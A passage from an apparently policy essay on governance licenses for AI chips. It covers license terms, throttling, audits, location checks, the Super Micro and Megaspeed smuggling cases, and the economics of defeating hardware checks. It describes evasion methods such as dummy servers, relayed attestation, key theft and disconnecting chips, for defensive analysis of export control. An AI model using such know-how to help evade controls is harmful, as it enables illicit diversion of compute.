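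A license can limit the amount of work instead of the number of days. The 2024 design moves toward this by counting clock cycles. O'Gara and colleagues list other things a chip could count, including arithmetic operations, energy and data moved to memory. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* proposes a budget of operations for each chip, so that a training run above a certain size would need new approval.

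A budget in operations fits the purpose more closely than one in clock cycles or days. To keep 100,000 chips below 10^26 operations, a regulator would limit each chip to 10^21 operations outstanding, which is 29 days of continuous running at 4 × 10^14 operations per second. If the owner found a way to get 25% more useful work out of the same clock cycles, this cap would still hold, while a limit in cycles or days would allow 25% more operations.

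An allowance for work doesn't run out while a chip is idle, so an owner could buy extra chips, leave them switched off with full allowances, and start them all after the regulator had withdrawn permission. An end date would prevent this, but the chip would need a clock that keeps time when the power is off and that the owner can't set back. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes a license with both an expiration date and a fixed amount of operations or clock time. On chips with a secure clock, that combination seems better than either limit alone.

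### A full halt or a slowdown

In 2024 the RAND Corporation proposed a milder response than the full halt in Petrie's design. Ansari reports that a chip with an expired license would drop to 1% of its computing performance.

At 1% of full speed, 100,000 chips do the work of 1,000 and would need almost eight years to perform 10^26 operations. They could still perform about 1.3 × 10^25 in a year, nearly as many as the short terms in the table allow. If a deadline halted the chips after 30 days at that speed, they would perform only about 10^24 more operations.

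An honest owner could use the 1% to save data, find the fault and install a new license, but not to serve customers. The 1% would help a training run very little, because chips working in step have to wait for the slowest one. So the operator would have to remove the slow chip from the cluster, just as if it had halted.

If a product stops working entirely when its license expires, the license can be hard to renew. Broadcom's *Cannot apply licences to ESXi hosts and vCenter 9.0* describes customers who can't renew expired licenses because the program that distributes licenses is unavailable. An AI chip that halts must keep running the part that accepts licenses, as Petrie's firmware design does.

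A slowdown is more useful as a grace period. Suppose a chip with a seven-day license ran at 10% of its speed for 14 days after the license expired. In that time it could do as much computing as in 1.4 normal days. For 100,000 chips, the total would be 490,000 chip-days, only 9% more than with one day of grace at full speed. An honest owner would have two weeks to fix a failed renewal.

The slowdown has to be severe. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (Ma, Forzani and colleagues, 2026) simulates controls that cut a chip's performance by up to 80%. It presents them as a finer tool than a complete shutdown, which it describes as disruptive, and addresses dangerous AI models as well as human attackers. After an 80% cut, 100,000 chips would still do the work of 20,000 unthrottled ones and could perform 10^26 operations in under five months.

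VMware's approach would fail against an adversary for a different reason. When a license expires, VMware blocks new workloads but leaves existing ones running, which protects a company's email and databases. But a large training run can last for months, so a chip that was allowed to finish its current work might finish the model the license was meant to prevent.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) suggests always allowing a basic set of safe actions, or requiring a license only for particular activities such as very large training runs. A late renewal would then not affect most owners. But the chip would have to detect what kind of work it was running, which is much harder than counting clock cycles.

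RAND compared its fallback to Intel On Demand, which sold customers licenses to unlock features already built into Intel's server processors. The comparison is weaker evidence than it was in 2024. 3DTested's *Intel quietly shelved the contentious "pay as you go" chip licensing program* reports that Intel archived the project's public code in November 2025, apparently ending active development.

Requiring a slowdown under the Chip Security Act would be no easier than requiring a halt, because a slowdown also hinders a chip's capability. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* notes that a draft of the Act put off performance throttling until after a feasibility study.

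### Longer licenses for low-risk customers

A regulator doesn't have to give every owner the same term. CNAS proposed that export terms vary with the destination and with the security features of the chip, and license terms could vary in the same way. They could also depend on how many chips the owner has, since a small owner needs much longer to perform a dangerous amount of computing:

| Chips held by one owner | Running time needed for 10^26 operations |
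|---|---|
| 1,000 | about 8 years |
| 10,000 | 290 days |
| 100,000 | 29 days |
| 1,000,000 | 2.9 days |

By this measure, a university with 1,000 chips could have a one-year license, while a cloud company with a million could have only a few days. Yet the cloud company may be the safer customer if its data centers are in the United States or an allied country, where the authorities have other ways to stop it, such as court orders or inspections. The license matters most where those methods don't work. Long license terms therefore make sense for large owners within reach of a cooperative court, and for small owners who are independent of one another.

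That independence is hard to establish. Under US rules from early 2025, since rescinded, a company in a country with partial restrictions could receive up to 1,700 H100-equivalents a year without an export license. rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* points out that the rules set no limit for the country as a whole. Fifty-nine front companies could together have bought 100,000 chips, for about $2.5 billion at the paper's prices. If a license regulator had treated each company as a small customer with a one-year term, an adversary that collected the chips would have had an average of six months to use them all.

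Paperwork won't reliably expose shell companies. BIS's review of certain chip sales to China requires detailed certifications and excludes buyers on its restricted lists (Yang and Shah, 2026, *BIS's New 2026 License Review Process for AI Chips*). A new shell company isn't on any list, and its owners can sign false certifications.

A patient adversary could earn a good record by running a lawful data center in Malaysia with 10,000 chips and passing every inspection for a year, which would qualify it for 90-day licenses. If it shipped the chips to China just after renewing all the licenses, they would have 900,000 chip-days left, enough for about 3 × 10^25 operations. With seven-day licenses, they would have 70,000 chip-days left. The adversary could get long licenses faster by buying a company that already had them.

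Regulators can make it harder to pose as a trustworthy customer. They could count companies with common owners or funders as one customer, return a company to short licenses when it changes hands, and limit the total licensed running time outstanding in each country. They could also give more weight to evidence that is hard to fake, such as tamper-evident chips and regular location checks, than to a company's reputation. The early-2025 rules did some of this by making one kind of trusted status depend on the applicant's ability to verify that its chips had stayed in the approved country. But location checks would have to be more frequent than renewals. Otherwise, an owner with a 90-day license could move its chips on the second day and use them for almost three months before the next check.

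## Self-reported use, audits and courts

A vendor that trusts its customers does not need frequent checks. Under honor-system reporting, the engineering firm installs the drafting program on as many machines as it needs, counts them once a year, and pays for any it has added, which vendors call a true-up. If the firm holds 100 licenses and reports 120 machines, it buys 20 more licenses and the leakage ends.

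The contract usually lets the vendor audit the count. Microsoft's standard terms for large customers, for example, have long provided for 30 days' notice and an independent auditor. A customer with too few licenses has 30 days to buy the rest. If its unlicensed use is 5% or more, it also pays for the audit, and the missing licenses are priced at 125% of the normal rate.

Those penalties are milder than they look. Suppose a license costs $2,000 a year and a firm reports only 100 of its 120 machines, which saves it $40,000. If an auditor comes, the firm pays $50,000 for the missing licenses and perhaps $30,000 for the audit. On average, underreporting saves money unless the chance of an audit is above 50%, and few vendors could audit half their customers every year. But a firm that refuses to settle can lose updates and support, and the vendor can sue it for copyright infringement. If those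 consequences would cost the firm another $320,000, honest reporting is cheaper whenever the chance of an audit is above 10%. Most of the deterrence in this example comes from the courts and the firm's need for support, so the vendor can manage with a weak license check or none.

Cisco, which makes network equipment, used to require devices to register with it and renew their authorization regularly. In 2020 it began to let customers turn on most features without asking and report the use afterward, typically within 90 days of a change. But it kept requiring prior authorization for features under US export controls, such as high-speed encryption. A customer who reports late can still pay what it owes, but nobody can undo the use of encryption by a country that wasn't allowed to have it. AI chips pose the same problem as encryption, because an adversary that trained a model without permission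 would still have the model after reporting it.

### What a state adversary can ignore

A firm's expected cost of cheating is the chance of an audit multiplied by the amount the vendor can make it pay, and either number can be zero for a state adversary.

Export control's nearest equivalent to an audit is the end-use check, in which US officials visit a foreign buyer to see whether the goods are where the buyer said they would be. BIS completed more than 1,500 checks in fiscal year 2023, but these covered every kind of controlled product. It had roughly a dozen officers posted abroad, one of whom covered Southeast Asia and Australia. Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, says in AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* that BIS has no reliable way to know where chips end up after the first export.

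In China, officials can visit only if the Chinese government agrees. Under a policy BIS adopted in October 2022, a government that blocks a check for 60 days exposes the company to extra restrictions on shipments, and after another 60 days BIS can begin adding the company to its main export blacklist. These penalties matter to a company that wants to keep buying, but not to a shell company that has already delivered its chips and has no further orders to lose. In those 120 days, 100,000 chips could perform about 4 × 10^26 operations.

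Courts are no more help with smuggled chips. Foreign vendors have won software piracy cases under Chinese law. In 2010, a Shanghai court ordered an insurance company to pay Microsoft 2.17 million yuan for using unlicensed copies. But Epoch AI notes that selling export-controlled chips is not illegal within China. A dealer in Shenzhen who sells smuggled H100s may be breaking US law, but a local court has no reason to order the chips' return. American prosecutors can reach the dealer only if he travels abroad, is extradited or has assets abroad.

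The vendor's goodwill matters somewhat more, because chips break down and owners want replacements. But Reuters reported in July 2025 that about a dozen small companies in China were repairing banned Nvidia chips. A state can also pay its own engineers to maintain the software. Refusing support makes smuggled chips more expensive to run, but it's unlikely to stop a buyer who has already paid up to twice the normal price.

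Only some owners lack these supports. A US cloud company with a data center in Malaysia has executives and money within reach of American courts, and it needs Nvidia's next generation of chips. Honor-system reporting could work about as well for such a company as it does for software. Huizenga's version of the Chip Security Act would in effect allow this kind of reporting for companies headquartered in the United States. The risk is that a regulator extends the same trust to an owner who only appears to be within the courts' reach.

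### Dummy servers for the auditors

In March 2026 prosecutors charged three men with diverting servers built by Super Micro, an American manufacturer, to China. The Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* summarizes the indictment, which alleges that the scheme worked like this:

1. Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder and board member of the manufacturer, and Ruei-Tsang Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office, directed executives of a Southeast Asian company to order servers. False documents named that company as the end user.
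2. The manufacturer shipped the servers to its facilities in Taiwan and then on to the buyer.
3. A logistics company repackaged them in unmarked boxes and sent them to China.
4. The defendants filled the places where the servers were supposed to be with thousands of dummies, physical replicas that didn't work.

The buyer ordered about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025. According to the indictment, at least $510 million worth went to China between late April and mid-May 2025.

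The manufacturer audited the buyer in August 2025. In the indictment, as reported by the California news outlet KION, prosecutors allege that Ting-Wei Sun, a broker they call a "fixer", took photos and videos of the dummies for an auditor who was elsewhere, enjoying entertainment the buyer had paid for. Some of the dummies later stood in a rented warehouse for a Commerce Department inspection. Surveillance cameras recorded Sun and another broker moving serial-number stickers onto them before the inspectors came. The department's announcement doesn't include the inspectors' findings, but Epoch AI notes that BIS put a hold on shipments to the buyer long before the indictment became public.

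*Super Micro case fixer pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Sun pleaded guilty to four counts in October 2026. Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and Chang hasn't appeared in court. Super Micro is not a defendant and says its current senior leaders didn't know about the scheme. Sun's plea is strong evidence that the diversion took place, but the allegations against Liaw and Chang remain unproven.

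A software audit works partly because the vendor and the customer want opposite things. The vendor gains from every unlicensed machine its auditor finds. But if the allegations are true, senior people at the server maker helped the customer cheat because they wanted the sales. The auditor in this case worked for a company that had already been paid, and anything the auditor found could only lose it a large customer.

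Dummy servers could also pass the audit because it relied on appearances. A dummy can have the right case and sticker, but it can't compute and draws no power. Epoch AI estimates that the $2.5 billion order covered about 80,000 chips, which would need more than 110 megawatts if each drew as much as an H100 with its share of cooling. The indictment, as quoted by Epoch AI, alleges that the buyer lacked the capacity to store or use the servers it ordered. An auditor who had asked for the electricity bills or switched on a few servers would have had good reason to be suspicious.

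### A count that was 50,000 chips short

The Megaspeed case is less clear. Nobody has proved in court that the Singapore company sent chips to China, and the public evidence consists mainly of counts that don't match.

According to press reports quoted by Epoch AI, Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between its founding in 2023 and November 2025. Nvidia's staff visited its sites and cataloged servers equivalent to about 86,000 chips. The difference of 50,000 is more than a third of the imports. Because most of those chips were new Blackwell models, Epoch AI estimates their computing power at about 111,000 H100-equivalents.

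*Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays Bloomberg's reporting on Nvidia's checks. In mid-November 2025, Nvidia said its inventory checks had found everything where it should be. But it had told US officials that its hardware partners sold Megaspeed 50,000 fewer chips than they actually had. In December, Nvidia said it had checked more warehouses that held the missing hardware, but did not say how many chips were there. Nvidia had also told Washington that it visited eight data center operators, but two of them said they had no Megaspeed hardware.

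There may be an innocent explanation. Chips can wait in warehouses for months until a data center is ready, and Nvidia has since said that it located substantially all of them. But an inventory check can confirm only the chips on the list, so if the list leaves out 50,000, an honest inspector can find every listed chip and report that nothing is missing.

US officials had their own chance to look. The Express Tribune's *US confirms probing Megaspeed over chip exports* (2026) reports a joint statement by the Commerce and Justice departments, which gives this sequence:

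- In 2024 the Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed for possible export violations.
- In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to the company.
- In June 2025 federal agents checked Megaspeed's Singapore premises in person and interviewed an executive. Nvidia put the company on a "no sell" list the same month.
- The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation, which was still open in November 2026.

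The statement doesn't include what the agents found. The ban on sales doesn't appear to have ended Megaspeed's supply. Stanciuc reports that, according to Malaysian trade records, the company imported at least 17,544 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, worth about $787 million, five months after the ban. A vendor that cuts off a customer depends on every distributor and reseller to do the same.

It's also hard to know who a customer is. C4ADS (2026), a research organization that investigates illicit trade, describes a network of owners behind Megaspeed who may have ties to China, and calls for meaningful checks on end users after a sale. A software vendor rarely needs to know who ultimately owns its customer, because it gets paid either way. Under a governance license, the same machine in the same building can be lawful or unlawful depending on who owns the customer.

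### CSET's comparison

If owners' declarations are unreliable, officials need some way of finding out for themselves where a chip is. Researchers at CSET compared the options in 2026. Feldgoise explained the study in the interview with Tavenner. It covered five kinds of location check:

- physical inspections, in which someone visits the site
- mail-in inspections, in which the owner sends hardware to be examined
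- video inspections
- inventory management tools
- geolocation, which includes GPS, estimates based on the networks a chip connects to, and ping-based location verification

CSET judged whether each method was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and ping-based checks met all four criteria. The others weren't secure enough, and some weren't accurate or verifiable enough either. The Super Micro case suggests why a video inspection might not be secure, since the owner decides where to point the camera.

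The researchers then simulated more than 10 million scenarios to compare the two remaining methods, physical inspections and ping-based checks. For each scenario, they modeled what each method would cost and how many diverted chips it would detect. Physical inspections did not detect more diverted chips per dollar than ping-based checks in any scenario.

By a rough estimate, inspections would check chips far less often than a worldwide ping system for the same money. The highest of the earlier estimates for the ping system was $12.5 million a year for servers. If an inspection costs $20,000 and exported chips are spread over 2,000 sites, that money would buy 625 inspections, enough to visit fewer than a third of the sites once a year, while the ping system could contact every connected chip daily. Inspectors could do better by visiting suspicious sites first, but they would need to know which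 sites those were.

A result that holds in 10 million scenarios is robust to the inputs that vary between them, but it can still be wrong if all the scenarios share a mistaken assumption, for example about how often smugglers deceive the check. The number of chips detected per dollar is a measure suited to an agency with a small budget, while a regulator enforcing a strict limit on an adversary's capacity would care more about how many diverted chips stayed hidden.

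CSET's summary of the cost study concludes that the most effective approach would probably add a small number of physical inspections to the pings, and Feldgoise says inspections are especially useful for following up on leads. He also says that ping-based checks have serious limitations, and Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) lists several. The checks are accurate to about 20 miles at best, so they can't reliably tell neighboring data centers apart. They don't show who is using a chip, and a well-resourced adversary could make a chip appear to be somewhere it is allowed to be.

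The first limitation matters least. Kuala Lumpur is about 2,500 kilometers from Shenzhen, so a signal in optical fiber takes at least 25 milliseconds to make the round trip, and a server in Kuala Lumpur can easily distinguish the two cities. Each millisecond of delay from slow equipment makes the location estimate 100 kilometers less precise. That is tolerable in Malaysia but could be a problem in northern Vietnam, near the Chinese border.

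Not knowing the user is a bigger problem, because a chip at its approved address may be rented to a Chinese company, and more accurate location tracking won't reveal that. *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage*, an opinion piece in Tech Policy Press, raises the rental problem and also argues that tracking chips in real time isn't feasible at scale. The claim about scale is less convincing now that Nvidia's tool covers more than 100,000 chips.

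### If the owner doesn't cooperate

All these methods work well on an owner who wants to pass. An owner who doesn't can interfere with each of them differently.

Attestation would have exposed the dummy servers. An inspector can send a chip a random number and ask it to sign the number with its private key, which a replica with a borrowed sticker doesn't have. The owner could have the dummy forward the number over the internet to the real chip in Shenzhen, which would sign it and send it back. The inspector would then have proof that the chip existed, but not that it was in the room. Timing the reply would reveal the relay, because an answer from Shenzhen would arrive at least 25 milliseconds late. A ping-based location check uses the same signature and timing test from a distance.

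The combination shows that whatever holds the key is nearby, so an adversary who extracted the key from a chip could leave a small device in Malaysia to respond in the chip's place. Older chips are another gap, because Nvidia supports attestation only on its Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations, according to Voltgrid News.

Inspections depend heavily on surprise. The Chip Security Act allows "periodic" audits, but Rehman objects that an owner who knows the date can move incriminating equipment before the auditors arrive. Nuclear inspectors come at random or on very short notice for this reason. An inspector who arrives unannounced doesn't need to test everything. If 5% of the declared servers are dummies, testing 60 chosen at random gives a 95% chance of catching at least one. But the inspector has to choose the sample, and the owner has to allow the inspection. If the owner or the host government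 refuses, officials learn that something may be wrong but not how many chips are missing.

A registry would help with chips that nobody declares. It would record every chip's ID, owner and approved site from the time the chip left the factory. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), recommends combining a registry with checks based on signal delay, which it describes as harder to fake than GPS. A registry would have turned the Megaspeed discrepancy from a dispute over totals into a list of specific chips that no one had seen. It would also reveal an owner who showed inspectors the same servers at two sites. But a registry alone still relies on declarations, so a false entry stays in it until someone tests the chip.

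Officials can sometimes track chips without the owner's cooperation. Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025) quotes a Reuters report that US authorities had secretly put tracking devices in shipments they thought likely to be diverted. A tracker can reveal a whole smuggling route if nobody finds it, but smugglers who know about the tactic will search the boxes. Trackers are also better suited to investigating a few suspicious orders than to supervising millions of chips.

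The simplest way to defeat a ping-based check is to disconnect the chip from the internet. The server then gets no reply, which could mean the chip was diverted or just that it is temporarily offline. Suppose 5 million exported chips are subject to checks and 1% are offline on a given day for maintenance, network faults or other legitimate reasons. Officials would have 50,000 offline chips to explain, and a few thousand more that had been diverted to China would be hard to pick out. They could wait a month and investigate only the chips that were still offline, but that list would include chips in isolated data centers as well as the diverted ones.

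Chips that stop replying can still give BIS a useful lead. A few from one customer mean little, but if 10,000 stopped replying in the same week, BIS would know where to send its inspectors. AI Frontiers argues that even imperfect location checks would help regulators direct their limited resources to suspicious activity. Avellar's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* lists methods that officials could introduce within about a year.

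But the chips would keep computing while officials investigated. If each renewal of a governance license required a successful location check, an owner who unplugged the chips or turned away inspectors would run out of allowance. The regulator would not need a court in the adversary's country or an officer on site. Enforcement would then depend on whether the owner could make the chips run without a valid license.

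## What it costs to defeat the check and how far one success spreads

An owner who gets one AI chip to run without a valid license has gained very little. The attack has to work on thousands of chips to be worth the effort, so its cost has two parts. The attacker pays a fixed cost, F, for the laboratory, the staff and the chips they ruin while learning. It then pays a further cost, c, for every chip it unlocks. If an unlocked chip is worth v to the attacker, after it has paid for the chip itself, the attack breaks even at

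number of units = F ÷ (v − c)

Suppose defeating the check costs $100 million up front, each unlocked chip is worth $30,000 to the attacker, and unlocking each one costs another $5,000. The attack pays for itself above 4,000 chips, far fewer than smugglers bring into China in a year. A $100 million attack on a $100 program that costs nothing to copy pays for itself only above a million copies. A license check that costs $100 million to defeat would therefore protect all but the most popular commercial programs, but it might not protect even one large data center.

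| F | c | v | Chips needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | $5,000 | $30,000 | 4,000 |
| $200 million | $5,000 | $30,000 | 8,000 |
| $100 million | $20,000 | $30,000 | 10,000 |
| $100 million | $30,000 | $30,000 | never pays |
| $100 million | $30,000 | $200,000 | about 590 |

Defenders gain the most by raising c, the cost per chip. Doubling F doubles the number of chips the attacker needs to break even, but once c reaches v the attack doesn't pay at any scale. One way to raise c is to make attacks more likely to ruin the chip. If one attempt in five destroys a chip that cost $50,000, the attacker loses $12,500 of hardware for each chip it unlocks.

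The last row shows why this is harder against a state, which may value a chip far above its price. v has some ceiling, because a state won't pay more to unlock a chip than the same computing would cost on rented or domestic chips. But if other controls close off those alternatives, breaking the license becomes more valuable.

### Class breaks

For most software, the cost per copy of defeating the check, c, is close to zero, because one person can alter the program and everyone else can copy the result. This is a class break, a successful attack that can be repeated at little cost on every unit of the same design. Vendors usually respond by issuing a patch, changing the next model or absorbing the loss.

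Nvidia had a class break of its own in 2021, when cryptocurrency miners were competing with gamers for its graphics cards. It gave one card, the GeForce RTX 3060, a limiter that halved its speed at mining Ethereum. HotHardware's *NVIDIA Confirms GeForce RTX 3060 ETH Mining Limiter Was Accidentally Deactivated* describes the limiter as a combination of changes to the hardware, the startup firmware and the driver (the software through which a computer controls the card). According to XDA Developers' *Ethereum mining restrictions on NVIDIA GeForce RTX 3060 unlocked*, Nvidia had promised before the launch that a "secure handshake" between the three would keep users from removing the limiter. It had also said that going back to an older driver wouldn't help.

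Within weeks Nvidia itself published a test driver that removed the limiter in some configurations. It said the driver "inadvertently included code used for internal development" and withdrew it, but other websites already had copies. PC Gamer's *Nvidia pulls dev driver that bypasses mining limiter* called the limiter "almost irrelevant" from then on. The miners had spent nothing on research and needed only one download per card. The failure did Nvidia little harm, since miners had paid for their cards like everyone else. In May it began selling revised cards with a new limiter, but this did not affect the cards that miners already had.

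AnandTech's *NVIDIA Fumbles, Releases GeForce RTX 3060 Driver Without Anti-Mining Throttle* concluded that such systems are only as strong as their weakest part, which here was NVIDIA's own release process. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, mentions the limiter to argue that a firmware license would probably be simpler to build, because it doesn't have to recognize what kind of work a chip is doing. That is probably true, but simpler firmware can still be released with a mistake in it.

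Petrie also explains why one bad release can do lasting damage. If the manufacturer signs and releases a flawed version, rollback protection won't stop a chip from running it until an update raises the minimum version recorded on the chip. A patch fixes only the chips whose owners install it, and an adversary has no reason to install it.

Licensing helps somewhat here, because the regulator can refuse to renew licenses for chips that haven't installed the fix. CNAS proposed a security module that would force users to update. Refusing renewal works on an owner who still needs the next license, but not on one who has already used the flaw to remove the license check.

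### Waiting for the next model

If the flaw is in the silicon, only a new chip can fix it. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), a set of requirements for protecting AI systems against states, says security features have to be in the design before tapeout, when the chip designer sends the finished plans to the factory. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) estimates that adding a change to all the leading designs would take one to four years. After the new generation went on sale, the old one would remain useful for frontier AI development for another 2.7 to 3.9 years, making the total 3.7 to 7.9 years.

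A video game publisher can tolerate a check that fails after a few months, because it has made many of its sales by then. A governance license has to keep working for as long as the chip is useful.

O'Gara and colleagues are more optimistic about replacement cycles. If AI chips last about three years, or a new generation arrives every two, attackers have limited time to find a flaw and must start again once the manufacturer fixes it. Using a variety of chip designs also helps, because an attack on one design leaves the others locked.

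Newer chips shrink a broken generation's share of the world's computing capacity, but not the amount of computing it can do. Petrie and Aarne cite an Epoch AI estimate that the installed computing capacity of Nvidia chips grows 2.3-fold a year. If growth continues at that rate, a generation that makes up half of the world's capacity when its maker stops selling it will make up about 22% after one year and 9% after two. But an adversary with 100,000 unlocked chips can still do as much computing with them as before, so the falling share helps only if the regulator aims to keep a rival behind the frontier.

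### What the attacker can afford, and whether it minds being caught

CNAS sorted the settings in which a license might operate by how attackers behave:

- In a minimally adversarial context, attackers spend little and are very averse to discovery.
- In a covertly adversarial context, they will spend substantial sums but still want to avoid being caught.
- In an openly adversarial context, they will spend very large sums and don't care who finds out.

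Ansari sorted attackers by their abilities. Commercial firms mostly look for flaws in firmware and in the logic of the license check. Existing techniques can address these flaws in principle. Well-funded non-state groups can also attack some chips physically, with equipment anyone can buy. States have specialized laboratories that can take chips apart and alter their circuits.

A regulator needs both classifications because the same attacker can change context. A state that has signed a treaty has to cheat covertly, but it can work openly if it renounces the treaty. Petrie and Aarne imagine hundreds of people working on a covert state program and thousands on an open one. As an example of companies keeping secrets too, they cite Volkswagen's emissions scandal, in which dozens of employees helped make technical changes that let cars wrongly pass tests.

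A company's location matters as much as its size. A small company in Shenzhen can tamper with smuggled chips openly, while a much larger one in Malaysia may have to hide any tampering.

Petrie's 2025 design, which puts thousands of small security circuits on each chip, is meant to prevent unauthorized use of 10,000 chips or more, mainly by a secret non-state project with about $1 billion. To stop that attacker on budget alone, the cost of defeating the design, F + 10,000c, must exceed $1 billion, or an average of $100,000 per chip. A state could afford more. The buyer in the Super Micro case alone ordered $2.5 billion of servers in two years.

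### Protections that trust the owner

Nvidia's data-center chips already have security features that a governance license could use, but Nvidia built them mainly to protect the data of companies that rent computing, including from other customers using the same machines. Ansari quotes a RAND finding that these features "do not protect the operation of the GPU itself from physical attack". The features rely on trusted execution environments, which are protected areas of a processor, and *Research Directions for Verifiable Crypto-Physically Secure TEEs* (Bellemare, 2024) describes the same limitation in these environments generally.

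Leaving physical attacks out of the threat model makes commercial sense. A cloud company doesn't want to break into its own chips, and it uses locked doors and guards to keep others away. Stronger physical protection would make the chips more expensive and harder to cool and repair. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) adds that competition rushes chipmakers into compromises on security testing, and that buyers are poorly equipped to judge the result.

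Certification to FIPS 140-3, the US standard for cryptographic hardware, doesn't establish that a chip can resist a state attacker. *AI Security Priorities*, a research agenda published in July 2026, notes that the standard was not written with state attackers explicitly in scope. It estimates that developing tamper resistance against states would take 18 months to four years. CNAS gave the same range in January 2024, so the field doesn't appear to have come much closer since.

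### Five defenses compared

Researchers have proposed several ways to protect a license check or the evidence that supports it.

| Defense | State of development | Overhead | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firmware license | Published design; estimated six months to a sturdy version | No new hardware | A flawed release or a physical attack |
| Thousands of embedded security blocks | Published design; needs new chips | Under 1% of chip area | A flaw that all the blocks share |
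| Guarded processor in a sealed enclosure | Exists for small devices, not AI chips | Unmeasured; cooling and repair are harder | One boundary protects everything |
| Tamper evidence with inspection | Seals and cameras exist | Seals, cameras and inspectors' time | No use where inspectors can't go |
| Hardware fingerprints | Tested on 24 chips | About three seconds per run | Identifies a chip but can't stop it |

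Each security block embedded in the chip under Petrie's 2025 design needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use less than 0.5% of the 80 billion transistors on an H100. An attacker has to disable most of the blocks without damaging the circuits beside them, whereas attackers usually need to succeed only once. If an attacker had to disable 1,000 blocks and had an independent 99.9% chance of success on each, it would unlock about 37% of chips. With a 99% chance on each, it would unlock about one chip in 23,000.

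That arithmetic holds only if the attacker has to defeat the blocks one by one. If the manufacturer copies one circuit 10,000 times, it also copies any mistake in that circuit, and the redundancy gives no protection against an attacker who can exploit the mistake in every copy at once. Petrie would therefore mix several kinds of block, with different cryptography or none. Ansari doubts that 40,000 transistors would be enough once designers added the protections found in payment cards. But even if each block were twice as large, 10,000 of them would take up only 1% of the chip, so the objection concerns design effort more than space.

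*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* proposes putting the AI chip and a separate "guarantee processor" inside a tamper-proof enclosure. The processor monitors the chip and can enforce rules such as a license. If someone opens the enclosure, the device can destroy its secrets and permanently disable the chip.

Banks and governments have used enclosures like this for decades to protect small cryptographic processors. Petrie and Aarne found four devices on sale with the highest FIPS 140 rating, made by IBM and Private Machines. Nobody has publicly broken them, although researchers did break an older IBM model. AI chips are much harder to enclose because they give off up to 1,200 watts of heat each, so air or liquid has to pass through the protective boundary to cool them.

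AI chips also break down. Meta's Llama 3 training run on 16,000 H100s was interrupted 466 times in 54 days, and hardware problems caused most of the unexpected interruptions. If nobody may open a chip's enclosure, a small fault can mean replacing everything inside. A manufacturer could put many chips in one enclosure and include spares, but an attacker who got in would then have access to all of them.

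Petrie and Aarne roughly guess that data centers could accept an extra cost of 1–2% in ordinary circumstances and 5% to satisfy regulations. Nobody has yet built an enclosed AI chip to compare with these targets. They also think that states can probably defeat the best current enclosures, and that the cost per device of doing so is difficult to estimate. So c, the most important figure in the attacker's calculation, is unknown for enclosures, which are meant to raise it.

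Tom's Hardware's *Researchers reveal chips that commit 'circuit suicide'* reports that researchers from the University of Vermont and the chip company Marvell demonstrated a self-destruct circuit on a 3-nanometer test chip. A 3-nanometer process is modern enough for AI chips, but the circuit still needs a reliable way to detect an attack.

**Tamper evidence.** Tamper-evident seals are simpler than these enclosures because they probably need no battery or self-destruct mechanism. Petrie and Aarne suggest borrowing seals and round-the-clock cameras from nuclear monitoring. Some Cold War seals could apparently be defeated, but a seal doesn't have to be perfect to be useful. Suppose an adversary has altered 10% of its chips and an inspector notices only one in ten of the alterations. Each randomly chosen chip then has a 1% chance of exposing the cheating, so an inspector who examines 300 has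 a 95% chance of finding at least one altered chip. This is good protection, but only against an adversary that wants to hide its tampering.

Tee and Happel (2026), in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, tried to identify chips by tiny manufacturing differences instead of a secret key, which an attacker might extract. Their program makes the parts of a chip race one another, and the order in which they finish differs from chip to chip. A number sent with each request changes the race, so the owner can't replay an old answer.

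They tested 24 Nvidia H200s with two such numbers and ten runs each. They used eight runs to register each chip and tried to recognize it from the other two. A single run identified the right chip 98.8% of the time. The better match of two runs was right every time (95% confidence interval: 98.5% to 100%). They have not yet shown that the method works for many more chips, or that a fingerprint survives aging, transport and changes in temperature.

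Timing may be a worse problem. Each run takes about 2.9 seconds, while location checks depend on milliseconds. An adversary who made the program run 1% faster would gain 29 milliseconds, enough to move the chip about 2,900 kilometers without its reply arriving late. Tee and Happel recognize this risk and say that several rounds of adversarial testing would probably be necessary.

Fingerprints would at least reduce the need to trust the manufacturer's keys. Nvidia's attestation requires that trust, so *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) also looks for an identity in a chip's physical behavior. But physical identity can sometimes be copied. Tom's Hardware mentions reports that researchers used an electron microscope to clone one common type of hardware fingerprint, which is based on a chip's memory cells.

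None of the five is sufficient in every case. Firmware is probably adequate against owners who spend little on evasion, and tamper evidence against those who admit inspectors but may cheat in secret. An openly adversarial state requires embedded blocks, a sealed enclosure or preferably both, and those are the least developed. Ansari similarly recommends adapting existing on-chip counters for domestic rules, where data centers cooperate, and using enclosed processors for international agreements.

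### Stolen keys

An attacker who has the regulator's private key can sign valid licenses for any chip without tampering with its circuits, so each chip costs almost nothing to unlock. If stealing the key costs $10 million and an unlocked chip is worth $30,000, the attacker recovers the cost of the theft at 334 chips and profits from every chip after that.

The manufacturer's firmware key is just as dangerous to a firmware license, since whoever holds it can sign a version without the license check. Petrie notes that the attacker might not need to steal the key, because an employee could introduce a backdoor or sign altered firmware.

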